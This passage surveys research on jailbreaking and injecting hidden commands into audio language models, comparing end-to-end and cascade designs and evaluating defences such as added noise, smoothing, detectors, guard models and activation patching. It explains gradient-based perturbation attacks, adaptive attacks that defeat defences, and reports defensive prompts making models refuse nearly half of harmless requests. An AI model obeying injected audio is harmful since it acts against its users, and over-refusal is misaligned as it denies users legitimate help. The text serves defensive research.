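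Differences between the language models also confound the comparison. FunAudioLLM, the cascade, complied with 82% of the typed jailbreaks, about twice the end-to-end average, so it was easier to jailbreak even without audio. It is fairer to compare how much the success rate changed from typed to spoken jailbreaks, which was a drop of 6 percentage points for the cascade and 34 for the end-to-end models. But the study had only one cascade, and typed jailbreaks worked 62% of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 13% on Mini-Omni, so a cascade built on Mini-Omni's language model might have looked robust.

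The end-to-end models weren't hard to jailbreak in general, either. When Chen and colleagues used the gradient to compute perturbations, they succeeded on at least 46% of harmful requests for every model they attacked directly.

Later tests of spoken jailbreaks gave different results. Yu and colleagues also used the nested-story idea, but with a more expressive voice. The spoken version raised the success rate from 40% to 67% on GPT-4o Realtime, using the JailbreakBench requests, and from 73% to 86% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, using MaliciousInstruct. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the success rate fell somewhat but stayed above 70%.

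Yu and colleagues conclude that audio models are systematically more susceptible to harmful instructions in speech. That seems too strong, given the result for Qwen2.5-Omni. The spoken version also added a tone of voice, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of speech from that of a persuasive delivery.

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* also found that rewording a spoken request can help it succeed. Besides the story version, two other rewordings raised the success rate from 7% to 17% and 18%. In the AUDIOJAILBREAK test, however, most rewordings stopped the spoken request from working. Whether a text jailbreak still works when read aloud seems to depend more on its length and the particular model than on whether there is a transcript.

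### Matching the language models

Billa removed one of these complications by giving both designs the same language model. For example, Ultravox contains Llama-3.1-8B, so its matched cascade is Whisper's large model followed by Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal also got matched cascades, but Gemini 2.0 Flash couldn't be matched because its language model isn't public.

The systems did ordinary tasks, such as sorting news stories into four topics, and nobody attacked them. To measure whether two systems gave the same answers, Billa used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

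κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two systems use four topics equally often and pick at random, they agree on 25% of stories. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or about 0.93. A kappa of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Ultravox and its matched cascade both scored 0.93 on news topics, 0.78 on common-sense questions and 0.75 on judging whether a film review was positive. When both put a news story in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

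Part of the apparent effect of architecture came from the language model. Ultravox scored 0.65 on the common-sense questions when compared with a cascade that used Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.78 when both systems used the same language model. The AUDIOJAILBREAK comparison did not control for the language model.

Qwen2-Audio was less like a cascade. Its kappa on the same three tasks ranged from 0.54 to 0.85, and for film reviews it was lower with the matched cascade than with the other cascade. On sarcasm, where tone matters, its kappa was 0.05. But it detected sarcasm correctly only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing between two answers, so the low kappa isn't evidence that it uses tone better. "End-to-end" therefore covers models that process speech quite differently, and a result on one may not hold for another.

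### Is there a transcript inside the model?

To find out why the two designs behave alike, Billa looked for words in the models' internal states. A language model converts its final internal state into the next token, and Billa applied the same conversion to the states at the audio positions. In Ultravox's last layer, 34% of the resulting tokens appeared in the correct transcript. For a recording that mentioned the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the decoded text was "the House of Commons in July". In Qwen2-Audio, the share peaked at 23%, and the decoded text contained fragments in several languages.

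Billa then gave Ultravox's internal text to a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B, as if it were a transcript. On news topics, this copy agreed with Ultravox (kappa 0.94) slightly more than the Whisper cascade did. A few words such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify a topic. On film reviews, where a missing "not" reverses the answer, the copy's kappa with Ultravox was 0.14. Ultravox did well on those reviews, so it must have been using information missing from the internal text.

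Billa also tested whether the models need text-like information by erasing the directions in their internal states that best predicted the words. Accuracy on news topics fell from 83% to zero for Ultravox and from 81% to zero for Qwen2-Audio. Erasing the same number of random directions left accuracy at 79% and 74%, respectively.

This is good evidence that the models can't work without text-like information, but weaker evidence that they rely on a hidden transcript. The film review task had only two possible answers, so a model that understood nothing could still guess right half the time. Both models scored zero, which suggests they had stopped giving usable answers. The erasure also continued while they wrote their replies, so it may have damaged their ability to produce words as well as their grasp of the speech. Ultravox still scored 64% on film reviews after a narrower erasure aimed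 at the sequence of characters in the recording.

### Background chatter

The two designs differed more in noise. Billa added the babble of several people talking, at the same volume as the speaker. A cascade of Whisper large and Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy across the tasks that depend only on words. The end-to-end models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on film reviews and common-sense questions. On film reviews, Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2 points more accurate than the cascade without the babble and 5.6 points less accurate with it.

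This comparison didn't use the matched cascades, so differences between the language models may again explain part of the gap. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* compared more closely matched systems and mostly found the opposite. It tested Qwen2.5-Omni against a cascade of Whisper large and a Qwen2.5 language model of the same size, after training both on the same written examples of the task. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter versions.

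| Task | End-to-end, clean | Cascade, clean | End-to-end, babble as loud as the speaker | Cascade, babble as loud as the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple smart-home commands | 99% | 98% | 66% | 60% |
| Intent of requests to a home assistant | 86% | 82% | 33% | 26% |
| Smart-home tool calls | 90% | 90% | 55% | 45% |

In a cascade, a wrong transcript can hide the speaker's meaning from the language model. In one case, a user said "Turn off the screen brightness", the recogniser transcribed this as "turn off this room privately", and the language model switched off privacy mode. The end-to-end model set the brightness to zero. It was less reliable on details, though. In another case, it played rock when the user asked for rap, while the cascade got the request right.

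The two studies used different tasks and models, and the second covered only one model family. They show that which design handles noise better depends on the task and the models. Neither study is much evidence about attacks, because noise tests have proved to be poor predictors of how well a recogniser resists adversarial audio.

### Why ordinary behaviour is a poor guide to attacks

In Billa's results, kappa measures how closely the answers of Ultravox and its matched cascade agree on ordinary recordings. An attacker looks for unusual recordings, so this agreement doesn't imply that the two systems are about equally hard to attack.

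Two models can agree on nearly all ordinary speech even if only one of them is vulnerable to a particular small perturbation. Suppose that both compute the same log-odds for "cancel the timer", except that one adds a weighted sum of the 160,000 readings in a ten-second recording. Each weight is 0.01 or −0.01, in a pattern unrelated to speech. With typical readings of 0.09, the added terms mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about 0.36 above or below zero. That rarely changes an answer, so kappa would be close to 1. But an attacker who knows the pattern can add 16 to the log-odds by moving every reading by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign. This multiplies the odds by about nine million, at a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 19 decibels.

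Real end-to-end models can have such weaknesses because their internal text consists of lists of continuously variable numbers rather than words. A recogniser discards any change too small to alter a word, while an end-to-end model passes it on to the layers that compute the response. The gradient can therefore be traced from the response back to the audio, however much the internal states resemble a transcript. The attacker can also push those states towards values that no sentence would produce.

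Attacks on end-to-end models suggest that this happens in practice. Gupta and colleagues' quieter perturbations still jailbroke SALMONN on some requests, even though Whisper transcribed the recordings correctly. Ultravox was the model family that behaved most like a cascade in Billa's tests, but in nearly every attempt in the AudioHijack experiments, an earlier version of it ran web searches that the user hadn't asked for.

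The inference is more reasonable for attacks that use recognisable words. If a hidden voice says "cancel the timer" and both systems pick up the words, their language models receive much the same instruction. A high kappa is then some reason to expect similar results, although safety training on speech could still make the models respond differently.

### An experiment that would isolate the transcript

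To measure the effect of the transcript, a researcher would need two systems that differ only in whether they use one. Both would have the same audio encoder and language model, with identical weights. In one, an adapter would pass the encoder's features to the language model. In the other, a decoder would turn the features into text, and the language model would receive only the text. The researcher would also have to type the harmful requests into both systems first. If one refused less often, that would probably mean training on audio had changed its safety behaviour, and the researcher would have to remove that difference before the attack.

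Attacks on the end-to-end model and the cascade should have the same perturbation limit and computing time, but each attack should be computed on the system it targets. Playing the cascade an audio file computed on the end-to-end model would test only whether the attack transfers, and would make the cascade look more robust than it is. In the other direction, Chen and colleagues expect a perturbation that makes a recogniser write a text jailbreak to have little effect on an end-to-end model.

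Each system therefore needs its own attacker. Against the end-to-end model, the attacker raises the probability of the target response y directly. Against the cascade, the attacker looks for a sentence t and a perturbation δ that make both the transcript and the response likely, by raising this product:

P(t | x + δ) × P(y | t)

The attacker should try several target sentences, because the one that best persuades the language model may be too long to force the speech recogniser to output. Running each attack from a few random starting points would also help, in case the optimiser gets stuck.

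Success should be defined the same way for both systems. For jailbreaks, the same judge should assess each system's complete answers, and an injection should count only if the system carries out the same unwanted action. It isn't enough to force a transcript in the cascade or get the end-to-end model to start its answer agreeably. Both kinds of attack are worth testing.

The two systems would face the same requests, so the researcher could compare them request by request. Suppose that out of 200 requests, both attacks succeed on 100, only the end-to-end attack succeeds on 50, only the cascade attack succeeds on 20, and both fail on 30. The success rates are 75% and 60%. The 130 requests with the same outcome don't help determine which system is more vulnerable. If the systems were equally vulnerable, the other 70 should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 50 to 20 would occur by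 chance less than once in a thousand experiments. Billa used this method, McNemar's test, to compare accuracy on ordinary tasks.

No published study seems to have run the whole experiment. Billa matched the language models but ran no attacks, while Chen and colleagues attacked both designs without matching their language models. Zhang and colleagues came closer in one respect, by giving both kinds of model the same task. They played the same adversarial audio to dedicated recognisers and to end-to-end models such as Qwen2-Audio and Audio-Flamingo-3, which they instructed to output only a transcript. But the models have different encoders and language models, and the attack only garbles the words, so the results can't show whether a transcript would have prevented a harmful answer.

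*Granite-speech* (Saon, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM models that use one language model in two modes. In speech mode, the language model receives features from an audio encoder and writes a transcript or a translation. In text mode, it responds to the transcript without access to the audio. Saon and colleagues argue that this preserves the text model's safety, though the model has to run twice. When it answers spoken questions, the system is therefore a cascade whose recogniser itself contains a language model.

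For translation, though, the model can already work in three ways. It can translate the sound directly. It can write a transcript and then a translation in a single response, with the sound still in its input. Or it can write a transcript in speech mode and then translate that transcript in text mode, without the sound. A researcher could try to make all three produce the same false translation, such as "Your timer is cancelled", under the same limit on the perturbation. If the attack failed only on the third, the likely reason would be that the translation step doesn't receive the sound, since the second method also writes a transcript.

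The match isn't perfect, because small additions to the language model's weights are active in speech mode but not in text mode. The researcher could check the effect of these additions by giving speech mode's transcript back to the language model with them switched on. A false translation also breaks no safety rule, so the experiment would be better evidence about injection than about jailbreaks. To test jailbreaks, someone would first have to train the speech mode to answer questions directly, without weakening its refusals.

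## Can the attack be cleaned away or detected?

Adding faint random noise can undo a quiet perturbation if the attacker didn't plan for it, but it works much less well against loud sounds or attackers who planned for it. Of the detectors researchers tried on AudioHijack, only the one that examines the model's attention came close to being reliable. Guard models and warnings in the prompt stop many spoken jailbreaks, but they also make systems refuse harmless requests more often.

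### Why faint noise can undo a perturbation

The defence in SpeechGuard adds white noise, an independent random number for each sample of the waveform, to the recording before it reaches the model. Peri and colleagues expected the noise to "drown out" the perturbation and the audio encoder to be robust to the noise.

The added noise leaves the perturbation in the recording at full strength, though, and in a linear model the attack would still work. In the linear example with 160,000 readings, random noise as strong as the perturbation typically changes the score only 1/400 as much.

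The defence probably works because real models are not linear. The attacker computes the slopes at one exact recording and chooses changes that reinforce one another there. Adding noise moves the recording to a nearby point with different slopes, where the changes may no longer reinforce one another. Recognising a word doesn't require such precise coordination, and developers usually train encoders on recordings that contain some noise.

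The table shows how often SpeechGuard's attacks still worked after Peri and colleagues added noise. The decibel figures give the strength of the speech relative to the noise, so the noise gets louder from left to right.

| Model | No defence | 60 dB | 48 dB | 30 dB | 24 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 90.3% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flan-T5, trained on transcription first | 90.9% | 8.1% | 4.4% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
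| Mistral | 93.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Mistral with extra safety training | 93.9% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Few people would hear the noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 60 decibels. It had only about 1.6 to 6 times the energy of the perturbations, whose ratios averaged 62 to 68 decibels. Such faint noise may have been enough to disrupt the attacks because each one stopped as soon as it succeeded, which left its perturbation little margin. Some of the remaining successes may come from the noise itself, because noise alone at this level had jailbroken these models on up to 5% of recordings within three tries.

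The noise also made the models less useful. Peri and colleagues asked three of them 100 harmless questions, and with 60-decibel noise the number of helpful answers fell from 42 to 35, from 79 to 70 and from 81 to 73. With 100 questions, any one of these drops could be due to chance, but helpfulness fell in all three models. Peri and colleagues consider the loss minor and suggest that training on noisy speech could reduce it.

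### An attacker who expects the noise

The attacks in the table were computed for undefended models. Peri and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack on one of the Flan-T5 models, in which the attacker knew the system would add noise at 24 decibels. The attack succeeded on 68% of recordings, compared with 91% on the undefended model. However, the average signal-to-perturbation ratio dropped from 60 to 10 decibels, so the perturbation had about a third of the speech's amplitude instead of a thousandth. The attacker was limited to 100 steps, and Peri and colleagues expect more steps would raise the success rate.

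This defence may be more useful against hidden injection than against jailbreaks, although Peri and colleagues tested it only against jailbreaks. A user who wants a jailbreak loses little by making the perturbation louder to overcome the defence. Someone who hides a perturbation in a meeting recording would have to make it about a third as strong as the voices, and the participants would probably notice. Very faint noise might not be enough even against hidden injection. AudioHijack's perturbations in speech had an average signal-to-noise ratio of 29 decibels, which gives them more than 1,000 times the energy of noise at 60 decibels.

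An attacker can prepare for random noise in much the same way as for an unknown room. Olivier and Raj (2021) attacked speech recognisers in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, averaging the gradient at each step over 16 runs with different noise. They included this attack because an attacker's poor gradient can make a defence with random steps look stronger than it is.

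### Compression, filters and re-recording

In AUDIOJAILBREAK, Chen and colleagues tried to clean the audio with MP3 compression, AAC compression and added white noise ("audio turbulence"). All three made jailbreaks less successful when the attacker wrote the whole request, and noise had the largest effect. But more than 20% of the requests still succeeded at least once in ten tries. The success rate for a single try may be much lower.

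Cleaning hardly affected the sounds that a third party added after the user's question. They still succeeded more than 90% of the time, even when the attacker had only one try. These sounds had no loudness limit, and some contained a spoken order to give the rude reply. Compression is meant to keep speech intelligible, so it preserves such orders. Some of the starting sounds worked without a perturbation, so cleaning had nothing to remove.

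Gupta and colleagues damaged nine of their altered recordings in four ways before giving them to SALMONN. The undamaged recordings succeeded on 30% of requests on average.

| Treatment | Average success afterwards |
|---|---|
| Keeping only a certain band of frequencies | 32% |
| Silencing short stretches | 23% |
| Removing noise with a denoising algorithm | 21% |
| Playing the recording aloud and re-recording it on a phone | 13% |

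The denoising algorithm removes noise and SpeechGuard's defence adds it, yet both made attacks less successful. This fits the idea that disturbing the audio weakens an attack mainly by disrupting how the attack's changes work together. Results varied widely between recordings. Denoising lowered success from 40% to 12% for one piece of music, while the frequency filter raised it from 33% to 50% for a spoken question. A developer who added such a filter without testing it could therefore make some attacks more successful.

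None of these tests involved an attacker who knew about the treatment. Olivier and Raj report that earlier work on speech recognisers found MP3 compression and coarser rounding of the readings to be weak against such adaptive attacks.

### Voting over several noisy copies

A system can also run the model several times and compare the answers. *SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) runs the model on the original input and nine noisy copies. A text encoder turns each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a clustering algorithm uses these lists to sort the answers into two groups. The system returns the most typical answer from the larger group. If the perturbation fails on most of the copies, the attacker's response ends up in the smaller group.

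Taking a majority vote across noisy copies of the audio makes the more likely result even more likely, so it helps only if the noise already breaks the attack on most copies. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of working on each of nine copies, independently of the others. It then works on a majority of them only about 10% of the time. If the chance on each copy is 70%, that rises to about 90%.

Su and colleagues designed SmoothGuard for sound as well as images, but tested it only on images and left audio for later work. Against an adversarial image trained in advance, SmoothGuard reduced the average rate of unsafe answers across seven kinds of forbidden request from 41% to 24% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 3.5% to 1.8% on Qwen2.5-VL. The attack didn't account for the noise or the vote, so these results are weak evidence of how well the defense would work against an attacker who adapts to it. A voice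 assistant would also have to run its model ten times for every answer.

### What randomised smoothing can guarantee

SmoothGuard is based on randomised smoothing, a method that can prove that no perturbation below a certain size will change a classifier's output. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains how the method works and why it is hard to apply to generated text.

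Suppose that a classifier f assigns each recording to one of two classes, "set a timer" or "cancel a timer". The smoothed classifier g adds random noise z to the recording x many times and returns the class that f chooses most often:

g(x) = the class y for which P(f(x + z) = y) is largest

If the winning class has a probability p above one half, no perturbation with a length below R can change the result:

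R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each reading. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, giving 0 for a probability of 0.5 and about 2.3 for 0.99.

The guarantee works because g takes a vote over many noisy copies of a recording. A small perturbation shifts the distribution of these copies, but the new distribution still overlaps most of the original, so the share of votes for each class can't change much.

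The guarantee is less encouraging for audio. In speech with typical readings of 0.09, a listener would easily hear noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. With that noise and a p of 0.99, R is about 0.023. Ten seconds of speech contains 160,000 readings, and a perturbation that moves them all by the same amount has a length 400 times that amount. The guarantee therefore covers changes of up to about 0.00006 per reading, or two steps in a 16-bit file, which is a signal-to-perturbation ratio of about 64 decibels. SpeechGuard's perturbations are close to this limit. AudioHijack's are far too strong for the guarantee to cover, though they might still fail.

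The system also has to estimate p by sampling. If 100 noisy copies all give the same class, p is at least 0.93 with 99.9% confidence, which makes R about 1.5σ. If only ten copies are used and all agree, the lower limit on p at the same confidence is barely above one half, and R is almost zero. SmoothGuard's ten answers may therefore improve robustness in practice, but they can prove very little. Seferis and colleagues cite earlier estimates that a useful guarantee takes 10,000 to 100,000 samples, and calculate that a hundredth or a thousandth as many would be enough with little loss.

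Open-ended text causes a more basic problem because the same answer can be worded in many ways, such as "Your timer is set" and "I've set your timer." If every wording counts as a separate class, the votes are so scattered that no class gets close to half of them, and the formula gives no guarantee.

Olivier and Raj ran into this problem with speech recognisers, whose output should vary much less than a chatbot's. Even with their most stable models, 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcripts. They therefore used a program that lines up the transcripts and chooses the most common word at each position. With a noise level of 0.02, the word error rate of DeepSpeech2, a version of the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked, changed as follows:

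| Method | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| One noisy copy | 63% |
| Vote on whole sentences, 100 copies | 69% |
| Vote on words, 16 copies | 50% |
| Vote on words, 16 copies, after training on noisy speech | 12% |

The last result is close to the model's 9.7% on speech without noise. In adaptive attacks on the best defended model, the perturbation had to be ten times larger before even part of the attacker's sentence appeared. However, the formula for R doesn't apply to a sentence assembled from several transcripts, so these results are good experimental evidence but not a proof. Word-by-word voting also suits a cascade better than an end-to-end model, because two good answers to the same question may have few words in the same positions.

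Seferis and colleagues keep the guarantee by applying it to a simpler property of the answer than its wording. In one version, a second language model labels each answer as harmful or harmless, and the guarantee covers only the label. This could be useful against jailbreaks, since it would guarantee that most noisy copies of a dangerous request still got a harmless answer. It is nearly useless against injection, because an attack that changed the answer from "Your timer is set" to "Your timer is cancelled" would leave the label at harmless.

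Another version uses a fixed list of commands as the classes, such as the commands for a simple robot. A voice assistant with a few tools could in principle check a command this way before running it. For free text, the second language model can group answers that have the same meaning. The theory allows for mistakes by this model but assumes they are equally frequent in both directions. Seferis and colleagues tested their approach on images, and nobody seems to have applied it to an end-to-end audio model.

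### Detecting AudioHijack

A detector is meant to recognise the attack, not repair the recording. In the AudioHijack work, Chen and colleagues first had the attacked model check its own response for inconsistencies with the user's request. This self-review caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless cases. It worked best on openly malicious responses.

A false alarm rate of 4% is a problem when nearly all recordings are harmless. If one recording in 1,000 contained an attack, then in 100,000 recordings the self-review would catch 28 of the 100 attacks and raise about 4,000 false alarms.

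Chen and colleagues then tested two detectors based on the fragility of adversarial audio. Each one disturbs the recording and measures how much the model's predictions change:

D = KL(P ‖ P′) + KL(P′ ‖ P)

P and P′ are the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the disturbance. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

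A detector of this kind raises an alarm when a recording's score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless recording, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Chen and colleagues detected attacks by masking some of the audio tokens, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.85. Masking fewer tokens worked better. At the threshold where the rates of missed attacks and false alarms are equal, both would be 21% to 36%.

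WaveGuard, the other detector, distorts the waveform. Chen and colleagues tried four distortions: coarser rounding, resampling, filtering, and rebuilding the sound from a compact model of speech. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for each, little better than guessing. The researchers suggest that these distortions don't remove AudioHijack's artificial echo, and that the model's probabilities are too unstable to use for detection.

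The signal a detector compares may matter as much as the echo. WaveGuard was designed for speech recognisers, and it compares their transcripts before and after the distortion. A change from "Cancel my timer" to "Set a timer for ten minutes" clearly shows that something is wrong. An end-to-end model has no transcript to compare, so Chen and colleagues had to use probabilities. A cascade could therefore be easier to defend in this respect, although their experiment didn't include one.

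The most successful detector uses the attack's effect on attention. For every layer and attention head, it calculates

D = W(recording) − W(request)

where W is again the share of attention, here measured separately for the recording and the user's request. A statistical method reduces these differences to a few main patterns, and a simple classifier separates attacks from harmless recordings. Its precision, the share of alarms that were real attacks, was 0.98. Its recall, the share of attacks that it caught, was 0.93. Against an attacker who knew about the detector and relied less on attention, precision fell to 0.90 and recall to 0.69, while the attack's own success rate dropped by no more than 10 percentage points.

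Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If half of the test recordings were attacks, a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.93 mean that the detector flagged about 2% of harmless recordings. In the example with 100,000 recordings, it would catch 93 of the 100 attacks but raise about 1,900 false alarms. An operator could tolerate that if an alarm led only to a request for confirmation, but probably not if it blocked the user. Chen and colleagues' detector only raises the alarm, whereas *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different internal signal to trigger a refusal.

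### Filters that read a transcript

An end-to-end system can still have a separate recogniser write a transcript, and the developer can run a text filter on it. But the filter can check only the words that the recogniser wrote. Let R be the recogniser, x the original recording and δ a perturbation computed on the end-to-end model. If

R(x + δ) = R(x)

the filter receives the same text with or without the attack and has to reach the same decision. The attacker doesn't need to do anything special to bring this about. The loss involves only the end-to-end model, so nothing in the optimisation rewards a change in the recogniser's output. A cascade doesn't have this gap, because its filter and its language model read the same transcript.

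Gupta and colleagues' quieter perturbations left Whisper's transcripts unchanged, so a filter that read only the transcript would have missed them. The labels from SALMONN's other encoder, which classifies sounds as speech, music and so on, also stayed the same, so a filter that checked for suspicious kinds of sound would have missed them too. Gupta and colleagues conclude that filtering the transcript does not reliably detect audio jailbreaks. In their experiments, though, the harmful request was typed, so a filter that also read the typed text might have caught it.

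In AUDIOJAILBREAK, Chen and colleagues tested a transcript filter. They transcribed their sounds with Whisper's large model and used OpenAI's moderation tool to score the text for harmfulness from 0 to 1. Undisguised sounds scored above 0.7 when the attacker wrote the whole request and above 0.3 when a third party added the sound, but disguising the sounds lowered the scores to nearly zero.

Checking the response avoids the problem of a misleading transcript, because a harmful answer is harmful however the attacker obtained it. Llama Guard 3, which reads both the request and the response, caught 94% to 100% of the successful jailbreaks in the same study. But it also flagged 50% to 100% of the safe responses, including some that only repeated the request. For jailbreaks disguised as innocent speech, it flagged every response, so its 67.5% accuracy was just the share of responses that were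 harmful.

A response filter does little to stop attacks that produce rude refusals or "Your timer is cancelled", because neither output is dangerous in itself. Llama Guard 3 never flagged the rude refusals.

The gap could matter for GPT-Live, since parts of OpenAI's safety systems use its transcripts. A transcript check can catch a dangerous spoken request but could miss a perturbation that affects only the voice model, unless OpenAI also checks the audio or the response.

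### Warnings in the prompt

Developers can also try to warn the model about attacks. To test this against AudioHijack, Chen and colleagues added examples of normal and injected inputs to Voxtral-Mini's prompt. The attack's success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points for every misbehaviour except refusals and phishing. This is not very surprising, since each AudioHijack recording is trained to work with many different requests, and a warning is one more piece of unfamiliar text in the model's input.

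Warning prompts had more effect in the AUDIOJAILBREAK tests on Qwen2-Audio. One reminded the model to respond responsibly, and another gave examples of harmful questions being refused. In the rates below, an attack counts as successful if it worked at least once in ten tries.

| Attack | No warning | Reminder | Examples of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, attacker writes the whole request | 75–96% | 43–68% | 43–71% |
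| Third party adds a spoken order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Third party adds altered innocent speech | 100% | 26% | 10% |
| Third party adds altered sound effects | 100% | 53% | 30% |
| Third party adds altered music | 100% | 43% | 23% |

The warnings blocked many of the sounds that relied on a perturbation alone, but none of those that included a spoken order to give the rude reply. Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-Audio didn't treat the order as irresponsible because its only sensitive content was one swear word. The examples of refusals also didn't cover this kind of request. The warnings may also have disrupted perturbations that were computed without them, in which case an attacker who included likely warnings in the optimisation would do better.

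### Guard models and harmless requests

A guard model is a separate classifier that decides whether a request may reach the main model. In May 2026, *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* compared VoiceShield, a guard model based on Whisper, with a defensive prompt. The prompt told the main model to answer harmless requests normally, even on sensitive subjects. The comparison covered ten open models and used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, all in synthetic speech.

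| Test | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request read aloud | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Conventional text jailbreak read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Request inside a role-play story | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request hidden among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| 20 combinations of language, accent and voice | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| 20 ordinary edits to the sound | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
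| **Average attack success** | **24.5%** | **16.5%** | **6.4%** |
| **Harmless requests refused** | **17.1%** | **30.7%** | **46.1%** |

VoiceShield stopped nearly all the conventional text jailbreaks, which tell the model to ignore its rules and so are easy to recognise. It did little against harmful requests surrounded by harmless ones. It also barely affected the attack that tried 20 ways of speaking each request, which succeeds if any one version gets past both the guard and the model.

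The defensive prompt was more effective against every attack except the conventional text jailbreaks. But with it, the models refused almost half of the harmless requests, even though the prompt told them to answer them normally. Out of 200 requests, the number that all ten models answered fell from 23 without a defence to 14 with VoiceShield and two with the prompt.

Everyday requests, such as setting a ten-minute timer, would probably be refused less often than these figures suggest, because the harmless requests in this test deal with similar subjects to the harmful ones. That similarity may be why the undefended models already refused 17% of the harmless requests. Still, a developer who looked only at attack success would choose the defensive prompt without noticing how much less useful it made the system.

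Neither defence caused much delay. VoiceShield took about 0.14 seconds per request, and it saved time on blocked requests because the main model didn't have to answer them. The defensive prompt made refusals shorter and therefore faster.

The comparison included no gradient-based attacks, so the 6.4% figure can't be used to estimate how well the defensive prompt would stop one. The closest evidence is the AudioHijack test on Voxtral-Mini, in which a different warning had little effect on most attacks. The comparison also left out commercial services, which may combine several safeguards.

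## Does changing the model's internal activity or its training help?

Defences inside the model can stop most jailbreaks by attackers who don't know about them, sometimes with little loss of usefulness. They look much weaker against attackers who do know. In the only clear test of this among the studies below, about two-thirds of the attacks still worked. Most of these defences also work by making the model refuse more readily, which doesn't help when the attacker's command is an ordinary one, such as cancelling a user's timer.

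### Restoring the activity that an attack changes

Each unit in a neural network computes a number, its activation, from the numbers in the previous layer. A perturbation can change the response only by changing these activations. Activation patching resets some of them to the values they would have had without the attack.

*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) first attacked Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni with projected gradient descent, using 246 harmful requests in three synthetic voices. Neither model complied with any of the unaltered requests, and adding random noise didn't change that. The optimised perturbations succeeded on 79% of recordings for Qwen2-Audio and 92% for LLaMA-Omni.

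The defence, which they tested on Qwen2-Audio, has three steps:

1. Run the model on the original recording and on the altered one, and compare every unit's activation in the two runs.
2. Rank the units by how much they changed, and select the top few per cent.
3. Run the model on the altered recording again, but give the selected units their activations from the original.

The ranking uses the average change over the L positions in the sequence:

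change in unit i = (1/L) × Σₙ |aᵢ(altered)ₙ − aᵢ(original)ₙ|

Suppose a unit's activation is 0.2 for the original recording and 1.7 for the altered one. Patching replaces the 1.7 with 0.2. Djanibekov and colleagues also tried silencing the selected units, which would change the 1.7 to 0, and adding 1 to each unit's activation, which would change it to 2.7.

They applied these changes to the audio encoder and the language model separately. Usefulness in the table is a judge model's 1-to-10 rating of answers to ordinary questions about speech, music and other sounds.

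| Defence | Share of units changed | Attacks that failed | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.5% | 6.77 |
| Faint white noise added to the recording | – | 97.6% | 5.96 |
| Denoising algorithm applied to the recording | – | 99.2% | 6.28 |
| Audio encoder, patching | 5% | 99.3% | 6.49 |
| Audio encoder, silencing | 1% | 99.6% | 6.49 |
| Language model, patching | 5% | 96.3% | 6.80 |
| Language model, patching | 20% | 99.1% | 6.83 |
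| Language model, silencing | 5% | 60.2% | 6.63 |
| Language model, silencing | 20% | 90.4% | 5.64 |

Patching the language model stopped nearly all the attacks without measurably reducing its usefulness, while patching the encoder stopped slightly more but reduced usefulness slightly. Silencing worked well in the encoder but poorly in the language model, where stopping most attacks required silencing many units. Adding 1 to 0.1% of the encoder's units stopped every attack but raised the word error rate on ordinary speech from 2.6% to 86%. The scoring checked for phrases such as "Sure" and "Here's the", so a garbled answer counted as a successful defence.

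But the two right-hand columns come from different versions of patching. To count failed attacks, Djanibekov and colleagues copied activations from the original recording, which a real system under attack wouldn't have. To measure usefulness, they copied activations from a denoised version of the input, as a real system would have to. Denoising alone stopped 99.2% of the attacks, so patching from a denoised copy would probably stop many too, but they didn't measure this. Patching this way would also require running the model three times for each answer.

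Djanibekov and colleagues argue that their defences hold up against a highly capable attacker who can compute gradients through the model, but the attacker in their tests computed gradients through the undefended model. An adaptive attacker would include the denoising and patching in the optimisation. In SpeechGuard, an attacker who accounted for added noise in this way overcame it on most recordings, but needed a much louder perturbation.

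### Steering towards refusal

Patching needs a clean or cleaned copy of each recording. Steering instead adds the same list of numbers, a steering vector, to the model's internal state for every input. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SARSteer*, computed such a vector from 100 harmful spoken questions. They ran each question twice, the second time with "I cannot assist with that." typed after the instruction. In each layer, the vector is

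v = average state with the sentence − average state without it

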